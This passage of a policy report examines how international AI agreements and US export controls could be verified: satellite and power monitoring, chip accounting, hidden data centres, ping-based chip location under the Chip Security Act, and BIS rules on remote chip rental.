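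A wrong guess about the type of chip can matter as much as any of these. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt, compared with roughly 480 at Horinger. With hardware like Google's, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 143,000, slightly above the top of Cottier and Bye's interval. The possible error also grows with time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. Computing per megawatt at the record sites therefore rises by about 40 percent a year.

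Images are better at testing specific claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane revealed 35 gas turbines at an xAI data centre, though the company had been offered permits for only 15. The company removed turbines after complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

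A Chinese claim from July 2026 is worth checking in the same way. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the AI developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. At Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts per chip, a full site of that size would hold over 470,000 chips. But when Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs, they found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Perhaps most of Z.ai's halls are still empty, the report is exaggerated, or the search missed the site.

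### Other evidence from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early catalogue, describes ten ways of checking an AI agreement. Five of them need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: remote sensing (including satellite and thermal images), energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Arms control treaties call such means "national technical means", and in the START treaties each side promised not to interfere with the other's. The paper suggests a similar promise for AI.

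None of these methods can establish which software a site is running. A cooling tower removes the same heat whether the chips are training a forbidden model or a permitted one, and an import record covers only the hardware. Huawei's documents describe servers at Horinger designed for both training and inference. An informant may be able to describe the software, but an outsider cannot confirm the account. Epoch AI often cannot even find out which company is using a data centre.

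Thermal cameras could help where the cooling equipment is out of sight. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be enough to show the warm parts of a data centre, but leaves testing this to future research. Thermal cameras could miss even a very big site if a state built it underground or pumped its heat into a large body of water.

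Electricity records are harder to evade, because every chip needs power. A verifier could obtain them by spying on the grid operator or installing meters, then estimate the amount of computing from the energy used. Wasil and colleagues call the method unproven and expect it to catch only large violations. A state could build its data centre inside a power plant, where the electricity never reaches the public grid, or beside a factory that uses a lot of power. If an aluminium smelter draws 500 MW and its consumption normally varies by 5 percent, a 25 MW data centre beside it could go unnoticed. At Horinger's rate, 25 MW is enough for about 12,000 chips.

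Customs data might reveal a surge in AI chip imports to a region whose declared sites do not need them. Customs data would reveal little about Horinger, however large it became, because Huawei supplies its own chips. Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, but a state can buy through shell companies, and many unusual purchases have innocent explanations.

Whistleblowers can expose sites that leave no trace in images or trade figures. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three of them received $83 million after Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' cash. Because a determined government can stop informants from reaching the verifier, Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, which the host country would have to allow.

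Intelligence services can follow up any of these leads, but governments usually keep their sources secret, which makes violations difficult to prove to other states.

### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to relying on finding secret data centres, because they expect covert sites to be hard to find and think advances in distributed training will let many sites work as one. Chips, however, come from a few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory to processor.

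The verifier can then draw up a balance for each country:

unexplained chips = made + imported − exported − destroyed − declared

Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. If China declared 850,000 and could not show that it had exported or destroyed the rest, 57,000 would be unaccounted for. Their combined computing power would equal that of about 43,000 H100s, or half of Horinger's. The verifier would not know where the chips were, but would have good grounds to demand an explanation.

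But if the estimate of Huawei's sales were 7 percent too high, there would be no missing chips. An outside estimate is unlikely to be accurate to within 7 percent, so the verifier would need the factory's records, and inspectors in the factory to confirm them. Chips on their way to a data centre also complicate the count. If chips go into use four months after they are sold, a company that sells a million a year has more than 300,000 sold but not yet in use. The import figures also leave out smuggled chips.

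Analysts can also use the supply of the scarcest component, which for Huawei in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, to estimate a limit on chip production. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. As with Horinger, this is strong evidence that China is behind but only weak evidence of how many chips it has. Epoch AI also expects Chinese production of this memory to grow quickly, which would leave other governments with fewer suppliers outside China to question.

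The worldwide figures have large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts a public count for China. It argues that Washington needs such a figure to enforce its own policies, and expresses hope that the government secretly has one.

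### Hidden and small sites

If an accounting of chips shows that some are missing, someone still has to find them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide the equivalent of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, which existing types of submarine cable can deliver, and the sea would cool it. Thermal satellites would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would do slightly better, but would have trouble identifying the source of the noise.

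Repairs would be the cheating state's main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Many repairs are manual, such as unplugging and cleaning a connector, and nobody could do them in a sealed capsule until a ship had lifted it. The state could install spare equipment instead, at great cost and with long delays.

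Building a data centre underwater would also be conspicuous. Microsoft's largest experimental capsule, which spent two years off Orkney, drew 240 kW, so a 150 MW cluster would need more than 600 like it. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely build underground or disguise a data centre on land as an industrial site.

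On land, *How to Catch a GPU* puts the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. That is probably optimistic for a site whose owner is hiding it. Epoch AI finds most of its sites through news reports, company announcements and similar sources, and warns that it may miss many below 100 MW. It estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably pick out even very large data centres without knowing where to look, because the buildings can look too ordinary. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the suppliers of other specialised equipment, who may know about a building that nobody has noticed in satellite images.

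The MIRI draft would require states to declare clusters of more than 16 H100s, a threshold several hundred times smaller than the satellite limit. A state could also divide 10,000 chips among 50 buildings, each holding 200 chips and drawing about 0.4 MW at Horinger's rate. The verifier would then depend mainly on informants and the chip balance. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that as the permitted amount of computing falls, the search for hidden sites will fail before other parts of a verification system. It also gives a reason to prioritise the factories, because if every new chip goes to a monitored site, the verifier has to find only the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began.

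## The US Chip Security Act: locating chips by signal delay

When a factory has made more chips than a country has declared, someone has to find the undeclared chips. The United States already has this problem without a treaty, because smugglers have taken the most advanced AI chips to China despite export restrictions that began in 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If each were as powerful as an H100, together they would have over five times the estimated computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus.

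The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders agreed in 2026 to attach to the annual defence bill, would require checks on where advanced chips go after export. The most promising remote check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal. The same method could be used under a treaty to check that declared chips are where their owners say they are.

### How chips go missing

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that use them. Others pass through a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro, and often through a distributor and a reseller. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a handful of major distributors and a much more scattered network of small resellers around the world. Grunewald, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip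 location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may contain anywhere from a few chips to 10,000.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts two cases from the press. A market vendor in Shenzhen was arranging a shipment worth over $100 million, and more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. US indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes for smuggling chips to China. These set a minimum for the total, which would be twice the known amount if investigators have found half of the smuggling, or ten times if they have found a tenth.

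US law applies to foreign resellers too, but American investigators usually need another government's help to examine a reseller's records or arrest its owner. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's conduct only if they know it plans to divert the chips, but they must look into warning signs and may not deliberately avoid information.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own admissions and visits to customers abroad. Its records show how many chips a customer has received over the years, but usually not how many the customer still has. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough.

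Inspectors can also be deceived during visits. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators put non-working replicas, bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers they had already shipped, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs and check the stickers for signs of tampering.

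US authorities secretly put tracking devices in some AI chip shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). They chose shipments they already considered likely to be diverted, so this method would not uncover a smuggler nobody suspected.

### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version. The bill covered chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, which include the high-performance chips used for AI. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says exporters would have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The bill set a deadline of 180 days after it became law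 for putting security mechanisms on chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, must make it possible to verify reliably whether anyone has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. Commerce would decide which of roughly four options to require, including timing a chip's replies and periodic audits at the customer's site.

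That leaves the department wide discretion. The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the techniques must be feasible on the day the bill becomes law. A reluctant commerce secretary could settle for occasional stocktaking. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a customer could prepare for them. Such preparation can be thorough, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case show.

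By July 2026, lawmakers were moving to add the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

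On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that his was the last approval the plan needed and that the final text was due within days. It describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so Commerce could apparently still choose the method. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

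### The industry's objections

Chip companies opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said earlier that year that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.

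Later events have undercut both positions. MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026, according to Newsroom America, that Nvidia had privately told Foster the tracking requirements in his bill were technically doable. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would expand its export-control programme by requiring "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool assesses location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 3 December, Huang acknowledged in the Senate that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

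Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to an Nvidia figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start or what will happen to customers who refuse. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the H100. But an earlier demonstration of location checks used H100s, so Nvidia could probably extend the tool to them.

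The companies' commercial objection is harder to dismiss. Foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports even a rough location to Washington, and buy from Huawei instead. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's processors. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no "kill switches" or backdoors, and Transformer notes that timing a chip's replies requires neither. Customers may still worry about what a future US government would add. But few could switch in the short term, because Huawei makes too few chips.

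### How a delay limits the distance

Ping-based location verification needs a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, and a secret key inside each chip. The manufacturer installs the key and records a matching public key, with which anyone can check the chip's signature but not forge it. A check then has five steps:

1. The landmark server generates a random number, the challenge, and sends it to the chip.
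2. The server records the exact time of sending.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and returns the result.
4. The server records when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key.
5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot prepare an answer in advance. Because the answer needs the chip's own key, another computer closer to the server cannot give it. The conversion in the last step is simple:

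maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the challenge, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

A dishonest owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows. This limit is useful for export control because a smuggler wants a chip in China to appear elsewhere, usually closer to a landmark in the country that bought it.

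Suppose a company reports that its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is across the strait in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds. Even Hainan, the large Chinese island to the south, is almost 2,000 km away. If the reply comes within 15 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore and cannot be in either place. A chip that is in Johor as reported could pass this test even over a slow, indirect connection.

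IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore separates the task of showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country from that of finding it anywhere on Earth. IAPS expects methods for the first task to be ready for use soon, but the second has several unsolved problems.

Ruling out a country is much harder near its border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so ruling out China would require a reply to a landmark in the city within about 1.4 milliseconds. The chip also needs time to process the challenge and sign it. If that took 2 milliseconds, the verifier could conclude only that a chip in the same room as the landmark was within 200 km, and the test would fail. The verifier can subtract the signing time, but no more than the shortest time in which any such chip could sign. Subtracting more might make the circle too small to include the chip's true location.

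Cables and network equipment add further delays. Fibre rarely runs in a straight line, and an internet provider may route traffic through a distant city. If a chip is 300 km from the landmark but the cable between them is 600 km long, the calculated maximum distance is at least 600 km. Congestion adds a varying delay, so the verifier should send many challenges and use the fastest reply. If twenty replies take between 14 and 30 milliseconds, the 14-millisecond reply shows that the chip is within 1,400 km, and the slower replies do not change that limit.

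### Narrowing the area with several servers

A reply to one landmark places the chip within a circle around it, and replies to two landmarks place the chip where their circles overlap. Suppose two landmarks are 600 km apart and each gets a reply in 4 milliseconds. Each circle has a radius of 400 km and covers about 500,000 square kilometres. The overlap is a lens 200 km wide and about 530 km long, with an area of about 73,000 square kilometres. A third landmark, off to one side and 500 km from the midpoint of the other two, could reduce the area further. If it also got a reply in 4 milliseconds, the remaining area would be about 170 km across.

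The example assumes that the delays include only straight-line travel time. If processing and detours added 2 milliseconds to each reply, the circles would have a radius of 600 km instead of 400 km. The lens between the first two landmarks would then measure 600 km by about 1,040 km and cover six times its earlier area. To locate a chip precisely, the verifier therefore needs nearby landmarks with fast, direct connections, and adding more distant landmarks would help little.

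Verifiers can also get smaller circles by using the typical speed of internet traffic instead of the maximum. If traffic on a route normally covers 100 km of straight-line distance per millisecond, a round trip of 20 milliseconds suggests a distance of 1,000 km, although light in fibre could have covered 2,000 km each way. The smaller circle is a statistical estimate, and an owner with an unusually fast line could be outside it. IAPS warns about "dark fibre", unused cable that a company can rent for its own traffic, which avoids much of the normal delay. Using the maximum speed of light in fibre avoids this error but gives a larger area. If part of the route might be by radio, which travels at about 300 km per millisecond, the verifier would have to make that larger circle 50% wider.

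IAPS estimates that signal delay can locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the conditions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a report relayed by Voltgrid News. An error of 32 km corresponds to 0.32 milliseconds of round-trip time. Accuracy of 32 km is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish two data centres in one city.

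### What the servers would cost

Cost estimates differ widely. IAPS expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The $1 million figure is plausible for a trial in the countries where smuggling is most common, but not for a network near every large group of data centres. The verifier could save money by renting existing servers, as the researchers did in the H100 demonstration, which ran on Google's cloud service.

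Either way, the system would cost little compared with the value of the trade it would police. The 8,000 chips in the Russian case were worth about $37,500 each. At that price, a year of the most expensive network would cost the same as 330 chips, which is less than 0.1% of the number that smugglers reportedly took to China in two years.

The price of the landmark servers does not include guarding them. If someone secretly moved a landmark 500 km or took control of it, every distance measured from it would be unreliable. Landmarks can test one another, since each should reply to its neighbours with a predictable delay. A verifier would still want them in buildings run by operators it trusts, and would have to adjust the network as communication routes change.

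### Silent chips and stolen keys

A chip without power or a network connection cannot reply. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many smugglers take them. The verifier would discover the theft later, when chips that should be running fail to reply. By then the chips may already be in China, though the verifier would know which buyer last had them.

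A chip may also be silent because it has broken down or because its owner keeps it off the internet for security. Suppose BIS monitored a million exported chips, smugglers had diverted 5 percent of them, all the diverted chips were silent, and 1 percent of the rest were silent for innocent reasons. BIS would then have 59,500 silent chips, 84 percent of them diverted. If smugglers had diverted only 0.1 percent, BIS would have about 11,000 silent chips, only 9 percent of them diverted. Its investigators could concentrate on customers with unusually many silent chips, which is one reason IAPS expects regulators to monitor groups of chips instead of single ones.

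The method also relies on each chip's key staying secret. If an attacker extracted the key, another device could use it to answer from a permitted location. IAPS thinks moderately or highly advanced adversaries could manipulate delay-based checks, but expects most smugglers not to try. It proposes combining the checks with a central register that lists each chip's identity, buyer and permitted location. Large-scale fraud would then be harder because the attacker would have to keep many false answers consistent with the register.

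A verifier could also check the chip itself. No two chips are exactly alike, and small physical differences affect how fast their parts work. In principle, a verifier could have a GPU perform a fixed set of calculations and recognise it by the pattern of its timings. This "fingerprint" would help to reveal that a key had moved to another device. It would have to remain recognisable as the chip aged and its temperature changed, and an attacker must not be able to imitate it with software. The method would also need a measurement of each chip before sale, so it would be difficult to apply to the millions already in use.

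### How the alternatives compare

In the 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning (GPS), methods that infer a location from the surrounding network, and pings. The CSET team asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner.

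Avellar and Grunewald rated several of the same methods for effectiveness, with mostly similar results:

| Method | Meets all four CSET criteria | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | High |
| Pings | Yes | High |
| Sending chips in for inspection | No | High |
| Video inspection | No | Medium |
| Inventory software | No | Not rated |
| GPS | No | Not rated |
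| Inference from the network | No | Not rated |

All the methods that failed had security weaknesses, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. GPS is accurate to about 3 metres in good conditions, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and an attacker can fake them with equipment costing about $200. A location inferred from nearby Wi-Fi routers or an internet address is also easy to falsify. Video inspections cost less than in-person visits, but a customer could stage the scene or use AI to generate the pictures.

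The main disagreement concerns mail-in inspections. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the verifier asks a customer at short notice to return particular chips. A customer that has resold them cannot comply, and a small random sample can reveal a large diversion. If 5 percent of a customer's chips were missing, a request for 60 chosen at random would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time:

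1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

The calculation assumes that the customer cannot bring a missing chip back in time. A smuggler with access to the diverted chips might be able to return them, so the length of notice is critical. Removing working chips also interrupts the customer's business, which limits how often a verifier could use the method.

CSET then compared the cost of pings and physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This ranking holds across a wide range of costs and smuggling rates, but all the scenarios use the same model, so an error in its structure would affect every one. The result is still plausible, because checking another thousand chips by ping costs almost nothing once the servers are in place, whereas inspectors have to travel to each site.

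The CSET team still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar sequence, starting with continuous pings, then occasional video calls, and visits to high-risk customers or where something looks wrong. Pings and inspections compensate for each other's weaknesses. The fake servers in the Super Micro case could not have signed a challenge, and an inspector can investigate why a real server has stopped responding.

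CSET's findings also suggest that the bill may be too flexible. CSET would let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, but the bill might let Commerce accept inventory monitoring. If that meant software without a secure location check, it would fail CSET's security test. Exporters would probably choose it if it were cheapest, and the law would then add paperwork without making smuggling much harder.

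### From export control to a treaty

Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test tools that governments could later use to monitor AI agreements. Experience with the Chip Security Act could show how often compliant chips fail to respond, how many landmarks a country needs and how quickly investigators can deal with anomalies. The technology would have to do more under a treaty between the United States and China, and neither country could run it alone.

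Locating chips by signal delay would need greater precision to verify a treaty than to enforce US export controls. US export officers mostly want to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country. A treaty like the MIRI draft would allow chips in both countries but only in declared buildings. At CSET's best accuracy of 32 km, the verifier would have to accept any location within a circle of about 3,200 square kilometres, twice the area of Greater London. A state could move chips from a declared data centre to a secret one across the city without failing the test. Pings could still expose longer moves. IAPS suggests recording each chip's usual delay and investigating if it changes suddenly. Moving a cluster 500 km directly away from a landmark would add at least 5 milliseconds to the round trip. If the owner had not given the notice that the MIRI draft requires, a change like that would justify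 a visit.

The keys would be a bigger obstacle. The United States can rely on Nvidia to check customers abroad because Nvidia is subject to US law. Under a treaty, China would be checking American data centres through chips made by an American company. It could suspect that the US government had obtained copies of the keys and was using them to make hidden chips appear to be at declared sites. The United States would have the same suspicion about Huawei, which would also have to build the function into its own chips. Both sides could send inspectors to watch the factories install the keys, but that would not settle doubts about chips already sold, including the hundreds of thousands from Huawei.

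Each side would also need landmarks on the other's territory, since a server in Japan or Korea could not locate a chip near Beijing to within 32 km. A host government could interfere with a landmark in an ordinary data centre. Embassies and consulates might be better because the host cannot legally enter them without permission, though it would still control the cables outside. A ping from abroad would at least show whether a chip was within a certain distance of the border.

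Commercial pressure would also disappear. A neocloud that ignores Nvidia's tool risks losing access to new chips, but China cannot threaten to withhold Nvidia chips from an American company. A treaty would have to specify how to treat chips that do not respond. Negotiators could be as strict with them as the MIRI draft is with broken chips, and count them as missing after a set number of days until inspectors had seen them.

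Some proposals would also make chips enforce the rule. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip shuts down or loses some of its capabilities if it cannot verify its location. This would give a treaty an automatic penalty, but it would also let whoever controlled the landmarks disable another country's computers. Baker and colleagues' rule that several parties must approve any shutdown would reduce this risk, but a government could hardly accept even a small chance of losing its military or hospital systems during a crisis. Countries would agree to a treaty more easily if the pings could be used only to report where chips are.

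Even a perfect system of pings would only show a verifier where each chip is, because the signal delay doesn't depend on who is using the chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location means little unless the verifier also knows who controls the hardware. It gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

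## US rules on rented chips: when user, operator and hardware are in different countries

A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet does not have to smuggle them out. The chips stay in a lawful data centre and would pass any location check while engineers in Shanghai use them. For years, US export law required a licence to ship an advanced chip to China, but not for a data centre elsewhere to let a Chinese customer use the same chip remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, concluded that export rules did not cover the supply of computing capacity through the cloud. BIS repeated that position in 2014.

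A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### Whom the rule binds

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides a "significant volume" of computing to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. BIS reviews applications case by case, the standard it had already adopted in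 January for sales of certain chips to China itself, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

A data centre operator that takes on such customers after buying its chips needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

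"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s.

At half their peak speed, 760 H100s take about a month to perform 10^24 operations, the amount at which the MIRI draft treaty bans a training run. A Chinese developer could stay just below the US threshold and still train a model that the draft would forbid.

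The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees an above-normal risk that chips will be diverted from those countries. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement if the transactions are reported, but sources differ on who must report them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes monthly reports by the companies themselves. Morrison Foerster places the duty on whoever exports or transfers the chips, which fits better with a rule about transactions.

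These reports cover shipments to American companies and do not record who uses which chips. For information about users, BIS relies on what it calls "robust due diligence". Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including direct and indirect owners. An operator that finds a Chinese parent company must apply for a licence, and BIS learns of the customer from the application. If the operator finds no such parent, BIS may never learn of the customer.

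Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five. Trade statistics offer some support for including at least two of them. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculate that servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which they consider too high for anything but AI hardware. They also write that, in response to the rule, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

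Two exceptions leave room for evasion. First, Chinese companies can still rent any amount of computing for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that a website shows. The same chips can train a language model, so an operator has to trust the customer's description or find a way to tell the two uses apart. Second, Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Export rules do not easily cover the chips in those data centres, because the chips never leave the country.

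### One chatbot, four countries

Suppose a developer headquartered in Shanghai rents 1,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, from an operator based in Singapore, and sells a chatbot to users in Germany.

A user in Munich types a prompt. The user's browser encrypts it and sends it to a web server that the developer rents, perhaps in Frankfurt. That server decrypts the prompt, checks the account, and forwards the text to Johor over another encrypted connection. The server in Johor has to decrypt it again before the chips can process it. On an ordinary server, the operator could read the prompt at that moment, although the contract probably forbids this. The round trip to Johor adds a little over a tenth of a second, which the user will hardly notice.

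The weights reached Johor earlier, when the developer uploaded a copy and kept the original in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a short-lived US control on exporting the weights of advanced, unpublished models, but BIS never enforced the framework, and the November rule removes the control.

The chips in Johor produce the output, which travels back through Frankfurt to Munich. The exchange leaves two sets of logs. The operator's billing system in Singapore records which account used the chips, how many it used and for how long, and how much data went in and out. The developer logs the prompts and outputs and can store that log in any country.

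| Place | What is there | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai (developer) | Original weights, engineers, perhaps the prompt log | Chinese authorities |
| Johor (hardware) | Chips, working copy of the weights, prompts and outputs during processing | Malaysian authorities, and inspectors they admit |
| Singapore (operator) | Contract, billing records, staff who administer the machines | Singaporean authorities |
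| Germany (users) | Prompts and outputs | German authorities, by sending test prompts |

An agreement could attach its rules to any of these four places. Under the November rule, whether a licence is necessary depends on where the developer is headquartered, but the requirement is enforced against whoever supplies or runs the hardware. The MIRI draft attaches its rules first to the building in Johor. A law on services sold in Germany could require tests of the chatbot, but would not cover other uses of the chips.

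The hardware's location is harder to change and easier to inspect than the user's or the operator's, so it is the best starting point for an agreement. It is not enough alone, because China could obey a limit on data centres at home while its companies rented chips in countries that had not signed. One remedy is to have two states report the same chips. Malaysia would declare the 1,000 chips and their tenant, China would declare what its companies rent abroad, and the verifier would compare the lists. A tenant that appeared on only one list would be grounds for an inquiry. This works only if Malaysia takes part and the operator knows who its tenant is.

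### What a check on the customer can establish

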